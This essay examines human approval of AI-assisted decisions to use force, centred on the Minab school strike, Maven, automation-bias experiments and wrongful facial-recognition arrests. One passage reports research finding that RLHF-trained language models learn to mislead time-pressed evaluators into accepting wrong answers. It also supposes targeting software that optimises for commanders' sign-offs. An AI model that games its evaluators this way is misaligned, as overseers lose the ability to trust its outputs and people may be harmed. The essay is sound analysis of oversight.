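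Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. U.S. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". This is more troubling than the lost note, because each review was a chance to find the mistake. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground had been visible for at least a year, and the reviewers either misread the imagery or never opened it. Alternatively, someone may have confused the age of the imagery with the age of the analyst's note.

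Three people told CNN that, shortly before the war, senior officers received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders disregarded the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) found this hard to excuse because the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

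American and Israeli strikes began at about 9.45 a.m. local time. The school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced a nationwide school closure. Amnesty International (2026) cites the provincial governor, who said the school was struck at 10.45. One father who had come for his ten-year-old son heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, while Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many struck the school itself.

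The death counts differ too. Crust News gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media at one point reported 168 deaths, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes to them a count of 168 children and 14 adults. The senators wrote of at least 175 deaths. The prosecutor's and Airwars's counts are the most detailed, and they are close to each other. Many reports describe a girls' school, although the prosecutor lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

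### What Maven did in the war

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the American military's main program for planning strikes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it worked in this war. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to hit a given target and proposed ways to attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that it uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents.

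*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Accounts differ on how large a part the software played in choosing them. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps find points of interest for intelligence officers.

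This dispute matters less for Minab than it might seem. Albergotti's sources believe the compound was a "deliberate" target that the military had selected in advance and kept on a list compiled over decades. The missiles also struck an hour after the campaign began, so it is unlikely that anyone discovered and approved the site that morning. But an error can sit harmlessly in a database for ten years until software that ranks the list helps move the entry, along with a thousand others, into an attack plan.

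### Three accounts of the failure

In March 2026, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists. Analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. A simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Officials similarly told The New York Times that it was a common human error, which new technology was unlikely to have caused. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An AI system told to check the site against public sources might well have found the school, but there is no evidence that anyone told one to do so.

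Bloomberg's September account relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan's summary, the investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It flagged nothing at Minab. If they took this to mean the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is too strong, because the inquiry is unpublished and lists AI as one cause among several.

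Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that looks for such deficiencies.

These accounts can be reconciled, because Albergotti's sources explain how the entry came to be wrong and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. Palantir may be right that its software was never meant to check the data, in which case the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Whether that was a reasonable mistake depends on what Palantir and their commanders had told them about Maven, and neither has published what they said.

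The warnings that CNN reported are harder to reconcile with the account from Bloomberg's sources, who describe people waiting for a warning that never came. CNN's sources describe commanders who received one and carried on. Both accounts could be true if the database marked old entries as due for review but Maven did not flag any problem with their contents. They still imply different remedies, because people who get no warning need better information, whereas those who ignore one already had enough to make them stop and look.

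Mistakes like this also predate the software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster.

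In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the neighbouring naval base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The finding that American forces aimed at the school is compatible with the database error, since a planner who thought the school was part of the base would have aimed at it. The mission considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

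### What is still unknown about the approval

Under American doctrine, a military commander decides whether to strike. Staff may first check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current, an optional step called *target vetting*. A separate step, *validation*, determines whether the target may lawfully be attacked and serves the commander's aims. Someone who validates a target without vetting it can apply the law correctly to a false description. The target was on file as a naval base, which is a lawful target in war.

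Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti's military sources said reviewers would normally check each target in the last 24 to 48 hours and, if something seemed odd, ask for software to compare old and new images. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison. Without a recent image to compare with the old one, reviewers had little reason to find anything odd.

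No public source identifies the person who approved the strike or establishes whether that person saw an image, the date of the image, or only a line in a list of targets. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the warnings were attached to the Minab entry or covered the whole list. The senior officers who assembled the list may not have passed the warnings on, in which case the final approver could have received a file with no sign of doubt. If the approver did see a warning, there was a good reason to refuse, and pressure or habit explains the approval.

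The inquiry should be able to settle this, since its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but in July CNN's sources said only a handful of officers could see the details. Central Command had also not ordered the usual full review of the intelligence by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which maintains the target database. One American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. On 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

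### What an approver can catch at each level

Minab helps clarify what "seeing the evidence" means. An approver may receive anything from a single number to the whole intelligence file, and each addition lets them catch a different type of mistake.

| What reaches the approver | What the approver can now catch | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A score or label | A breach of a simple rule, such as a score below the cut-off | Nearly every factual error |
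| A summary | Gaps in the reasoning, or a target with little military value | Anything the summary omits or distorts |
| The sources | Mistranslations, misread images, one source counted twice | Evidence that was once true and no longer is |
| The dates of the sources | Stale evidence | Recent evidence that is wrong |
| Contrary evidence | An error that somebody else has already noticed | An error that nobody has noticed |

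In the invented Airwars case, Christo's analyst had a score and some of the sources, but no reliable translation of the message that had made the case urgent. At Minab, the label "naval facility" would have raised no suspicion, and a summary would have repeated it. An image from before the conversion would have seemed to confirm the label, because it would have shown a real military compound. The date on that image would have given the approver a reason to ask for a newer one, and the 2019 note would have clarified whether the site was still military.

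A senior officer with a thousand targets to approve cannot study a thousand intelligence files, and commanders have staff so that they do not have to. This is a fair objection to sending the approver everything. But a date and a mark showing that an analyst once disagreed take up only a few characters each, and the approver can use them to decide which files to send back without doing the analyst's work.

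The follow-up need not take long either. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare the picture on file with a current one, a thousand targets take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Checking only entries more than a few years old would take less time. This assumes that current images exist and that the change is visible from above, as it was at Minab.

Software could do some of this comparison, though its record is mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those numbers are old, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from noticing that a wall has appeared. Even a mediocre tool may be useful for a first pass if it sends doubtful sites to a person and nobody treats the rest as cleared.

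### Two signatures on one record

Armies often respond to a mistake by adding another reviewer. This works well when the first reviewer was careless but fails when the record is wrong, because the second reviewer reads the same record.

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that an approver refuses. Let *v* be the share of errors that are visible somewhere in the file, *c* the chance that one reviewer catches a visible error, and *n* the number of reviewers. If any reviewer can stop the strike, and they miss visible errors independently of each other, then

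detection rate = *v* × (1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ)

Suppose 40 percent of errors are visible in the file and each reviewer catches 80 percent of those. One reviewer stops 32 percent of the wrong recommendations, two stop 38 percent, and adding more can never raise the total above 40 percent. If a better file, with dates and a second source, makes 70 percent of errors visible, a single reviewer stops 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but the share of errors that are visible always limits what reviewers can catch, and only better evidence can raise that limit. A second reviewer who trusts the first one's signature adds even less than this calculation suggests.

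In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee that July that his officers had used a flawed method to locate the agency's building on a map. Staff then checked the location against several military and intelligence databases, but none had the correct address for the embassy, which had moved a few years earlier. Because the databases shared this omission, checking several of them did not reveal the mistake.

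Repeated review can make a bad record more persuasive. A file last reviewed in 2025 looks current, although the reviewer may only have confirmed that the 2013 entry was still there. A useful record would show the date of the last signature, when somebody last looked at fresh evidence, and what that evidence was. According to a former defence official in Reader Supported News, a site in the database may not get another review until someone considers striking it. The approver's request for a strike is then the last chance to catch an old error.

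A second check is usefully independent only if it can reach a different result from the first. It could use a new satellite image, a public map, or a source that did not contribute to the original entry. The Los Angeles Times report mentions a proposal to automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But public listings also contain mistakes, and an enemy could plant false ones to protect a real base. A conflict between the two sources should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatic removal of the target.

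### Secrecy and summaries

Some evidence is hidden from the approver on purpose. Intelligence services divide secret material into compartments and give each person access only to what the job requires, to protect informants and intercepts from leaks. An approver may therefore receive a conclusion and an assurance that the source is reliable, but have no way to learn who the source is. Two reports may then seem to confirm each other when both came from the same person.

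Compartments can also separate a report from its correction. In 2002 the DIA issued a notice that an Iraqi informant on mobile biological-weapons laboratories had fabricated information. The presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the agency had not attached this warning to the informant's original reports. The United States used his claims in its case for war at the United Nations in February 2003. The analyst's note on Minab seems to have become separated in a similar way, though by all accounts the cause was poor engineering more than secrecy.

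Cohen's sources say that Central Command and the Pentagon have increasingly used classification powers meant for highly sensitive material to restrict even basic planning details of the Iran war. One said that these restrictions stop the services from covering "each other's weaknesses". The restrictions on the inquiry also kept back lessons from the interviews that could have helped commanders who were still approving strikes. There are sound reasons to keep a spy's identity from an approver, but there seems to be no good reason to withhold the age of a photograph.

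Language models add another layer between the approver and the evidence. A model that summarises forty documents can save hours, and it may flag a contradiction that a tired officer would miss. But it can only summarise what it receives. If the model had no access to the tool that held the 2019 note, its summary of the official entry on Minab could not have included that note.

A summary can also lose the qualifications that an approver most needs. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 machine summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Many summaries turned a limited finding into a broad one, and the odds of this were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts. Current models may well do better, and scientific articles aren't intelligence reports. Still, a summary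 could shorten "appears to have been a naval facility in 2013" to "naval facility", and the approver would see neither the doubt nor the date.

Readers do not reliably notice the loss. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An approver who gets a full page of fluent reasoning may feel better informed than one who gets a bare label, without being any better at spotting an error.

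### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Experimental results are mostly discouraging for designers who hope that explaining a system's recommendations will help people catch its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

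In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Workers without help were right 59 percent of the time. Those who read a model's explanation were right 74 percent of the time, and those who read passages from Wikipedia were right 73 percent of the time but took longer. A veto matters most when the model is wrong. When the model's explanation was wrong, the workers who read it were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who read the passages.

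Professional training does not remove the problem. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, and in the biased cases these maps often highlighted something irrelevant. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from clinicians who saw no heat maps was small enough to be due to chance.

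*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues persuasively that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't help them do this. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's answer, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether that answer was right.

Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but checking a route that somebody has drawn takes only a moment. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) used this difference in five experiments with 731 people. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but not when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. People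 also relied less blindly on the machine when a correct answer earned them more money, which suggests that they weighed the effort of checking against its benefit.

The same comparison applies to a target file. Suppose an analyst has three minutes to review a file and would need five hours to establish from scratch who the man is. If the system points to one recorded call in which he gives his name, she can listen to it in two minutes. If it reports that his communications resemble those of known militants in 200 respects, she would have to go through the communications herself to check, which would take the full five hours. She can only accept the explanation or ignore it.

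An explanation may be easy to check but leave out what the approver needs to know. Suppose Maven had explained the Minab recommendation by saying that the official database listed the building as part of a naval base. This would have described the software's reasoning accurately, and an approver could have confirmed the listing in seconds without discovering that it was wrong. A current photograph beside the one on file would have been far more useful, because the approver could have recognised the playground.

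Software that learns from human approval may also get better at winning approval without getting better at its task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found this in models trained on human ratings of their answers. After this training, evaluators with only a few minutes to check accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percent on questions about a long text and 18 percent on programming problems. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained targeting software this way. But a supplier that used commanders' past approvals as its measure of a good recommendation would reward the system for producing files that commanders sign, even if those files misidentify the target.

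## How people treat a machine's recommendation

An approver with enough time and a good file can still give the machine's answer too much or too little weight. Automation bias can cause omission errors, as it may have at Minab, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite habit of rejecting correct machine advice in favour of one's own judgement.

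### Students in a simulated cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulation. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. To check the aid, a student only had to look at another part of the same screen.

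Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes 100 events over eight flights. The aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it didn't flag, while students without an aid missed only 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

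The aid still did more good than harm in the simulation. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On average they underrated it, guessing that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Too much trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain their mistakes very well. It seems more likely that many of them stopped looking at the gauges. Aviation Today (2000) reports several explanations from Skitka: people prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, they make less effort when they share a job, even with a machine, and they tend to obey anything that seems to have authority.

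Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 study in which a checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who used an automated checklist, 75 percent did so, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional one. The paper also cites a later study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

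In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Requiring a second person's approval may therefore prevent few additional errors, even when the evidence of them is on the screen.

### Why a good system's errors are harder to catch

A better machine usually leads to fewer problems overall. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. After checking 200 files and finding nothing wrong, an approver has learned that checking is a waste of effort.

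Deferring to a good machine can be rational. Suppose an approver working alone is right 90 percent of the time about whether a person is a combatant, the machine is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the two will disagree 108 times, and the machine will be right in 99 of those. An approver who knows these odds and has nothing else to go on should defer every time, but will then stop none of the machine's ten errors. If the machine were right only 80 percent of the time, the two would disagree 260 times and the approver would be right in 180 of those, so it would make sense for the approver to overrule the machine whenever they disagreed.

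Approvers usually have other evidence, however. Their average accuracy matters much less when the file contains a specific fact that doesn't fit the machine's answer, such as a playground in a photograph. A veto over a very accurate system should rest on such facts, because a vague feeling that something is off will be wrong most of the time.

Rare errors are also harder to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in artificial images of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets the volunteers missed quadrupled, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The same article notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect. *Individual differences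 predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when 10 percent of the images or fewer contain one. Working in pairs or answering more slowly did not solve the problem.

This is partly because people who rarely find anything become more inclined to answer "nothing there", and do so sooner. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This shift reduces both false alarms and correct detections. An approver who shifted in the same way would have a lower false refusal rate (the share of correct recommendations refused) but also a lower detection rate.

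A hypothetical example shows how an approver's growing trust in a system could weaken a veto. One system makes ten wrong recommendations in every 100, and its approver misses a tenth of them, so one wrong strike goes ahead. A better system makes only one wrong recommendation in every 100, but its approver has grown used to agreeing and misses 40 percent of the errors, so an average of 0.4 wrong strikes go ahead per 100 recommendations. The system's error rate is ten times lower, but the rate of wrong strikes is only two and a half times lower. If commanders are pleased enough with the new system to accept three times as many recommendations, more wrong strikes go ahead than before.

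Nobody seems to have measured this effect in people who approve strikes, and reading an intelligence file differs from searching an X-ray image. In both tasks, though, people look for a few bad cases among many good ones and often never learn which ones they missed.

### Telling friend from enemy in seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban residents. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. The index of background mainly measured exposure to AI,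 since familiarity and experience made up four-fifths of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change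 their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, modelled rate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
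| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The rates in the top row are low partly because they include every round, and in about half the rounds the advice was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The modelled rates exclude those rounds and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

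In the bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 rounds. If about half of their 516 rounds had correct advice, that is nearly nine out of ten, so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice is therefore doubtful, because the published counts don't show how often either group turned down advice that would have corrected a mistake.

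The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. Their statistical model gives this only limited support, because a person's AI background had no detectable effect on the error once the model accounted for the person's group. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

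The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser, machine or human, as extensively tested. The description had almost no effect on the civilians' answers. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in an army that tests its systems honestly, it would be. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to an assurance they could not check, and an officer whose superiors overstate a system's reliability might do the same.

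There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to a targeting centre. The participants were cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The design could not detect omission errors. Participants had no commander asking for more targets, and a wrong answer did not kill anyone. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which was the safer order in the luggage experiment and the reverse of the order in Gaza.

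Evidence from working professionals is less reassuring. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the machine's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from the harmful changes larger, but did not make those changes more common.

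### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the first incident found that Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed as well. The crew believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms.

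This was a commission error, since people acted on a wrong classification. Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators complied even though they had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That trust made sense in a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal, but it was dangerous in 2003, when there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky.

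The USS Vincennes is the usual example of the opposite failure. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a military code and a descent towards the ship, as if an Iranian F-14 fighter were attacking. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how they read their screens. Aegis supplied data and did not recommend holding fire. Nothing indicates that anyone saw the correct data and distrusted it because it came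 from a computer, so this is at most a loose example of algorithm aversion.

On the Vincennes, the machine's data gave the crew a reason not to fire. The case matters for anyone designing a veto, because people often assume that the machine proposes force and the human restrains it, and that distrusting the machine is therefore the cautious choice.

### What the figures from Somalia can show

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published an analysis of early American use of Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven's image-recognition software reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in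 the two years after it. The share of strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike, and with so few strikes, much of that rise could be chance.

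More seriously, other things changed at the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that had required near certainty before a strike. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes rose dramatically after the directive. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without the software. The "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, so it is not a clean baseline for measuring their effect either.

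A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi accepts that drawing firm conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without that information. Shabibi's more modest finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair. Even perfect records of Maven's use would not show whether approvers deferred to it unless they also included what each approver saw and how often anyone refused.

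Shabibi's article describes a case from the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error was in treating it as a threat, a judgement that the detection could not support.

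### Bias or procedure

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of deference is a fault in the person or a result of the rules they work under. Kahn and colleagues see automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training, but they hold senior officers responsible when the standard procedures those officers wrote tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias more strictly, counting an error only if the operator could have found evidence against the machine's answer with the effort one can expect from a person in that job. They distinguish "weak" bias, in which the operator never looks at that evidence, from "strong" bias, in which the operator sees it and follows the machine anyway. Skitka's students may well have shown the weak form, while the pathologists who abandoned their own correct estimates showed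 the strong form.

They argue that, on this definition, the Lavender killings were wrongful use of the system rather than a result of automation bias if the reviewers had no reasonable chance to check. The conclusion seems right, though a better argument for it than lack of time is that the army let reviewers approve targets without examining the underlying intelligence. B. followed the procedure, and an officer with no automation bias could have approved the same names.

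Procedure can't be the whole explanation. Skitka's students were told not to trust the aid completely, and no superior was rushing them, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Even if a commander writes excellent rules, some approvers will stop checking the machine's recommendations.

The two causes also reinforce each other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists fatigue, workload, training, accountability and screen design among the causes of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system controls many of these. Yet the EU's AI Act explicitly requires the system's supplier to make overseers aware of the bias. Alberdi (2009) warns that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests remedies such as retraining that do not address all the causes.

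The causes are also hard to tell apart after the event. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because psychologists usually need many decisions to establish it. An inquiry into one bad strike can find out what the rules said, how long the approver had and what was on the screen, but it can seldom establish whether the approver deferred to the machine or weighed the evidence and got it wrong. The documented evidence from real uses of force therefore favours procedure as the explanation, but this is partly because inattention, unlike rules, usually leaves no record.

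Some people defer to a machine that they neither trust nor have orders to follow. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think such tools predicted behaviour very reliably, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision.

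## Approval in policing and law enforcement

Police officers and judges also approve force on a machine's recommendation, though usually in the form of an arrest, a search or a detention. Outsiders can learn far more about these approvals than about those for air strikes, because wrongly arrested people can get a lawyer, question the detective in court and sue.

### From a list of faces to an arrest

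Facial recognition software measures the face in a picture and searches a database for the most similar photographs. It usually returns a list of candidates whether or not the person police want is in the database, and someone then has to decide whether any of them is that person.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how one such list led to a man being jailed. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri, and left him with a brain injury. After months without a suspect, detective Matthew Shute took a still from a blurry video, in which a hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face, and used software to compare it with more than 250,000 mug shots. The software returned several names, and Shute pursued Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene. Under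 the city's policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to rely on them alone.

In August 2021 detectives showed photographs of six men to Feldman, who said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then wavered. Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and Feldman picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, which said only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the body-camera video of the lineup and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute had said in court, when questioned by Gatlin's lawyer, that he did not believe this was a reliable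 way to identify a suspect.

A witness had nominally confirmed the match. But Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that the software may find someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people could not tell the two apart. A witness who sees that face among five others will naturally choose it.

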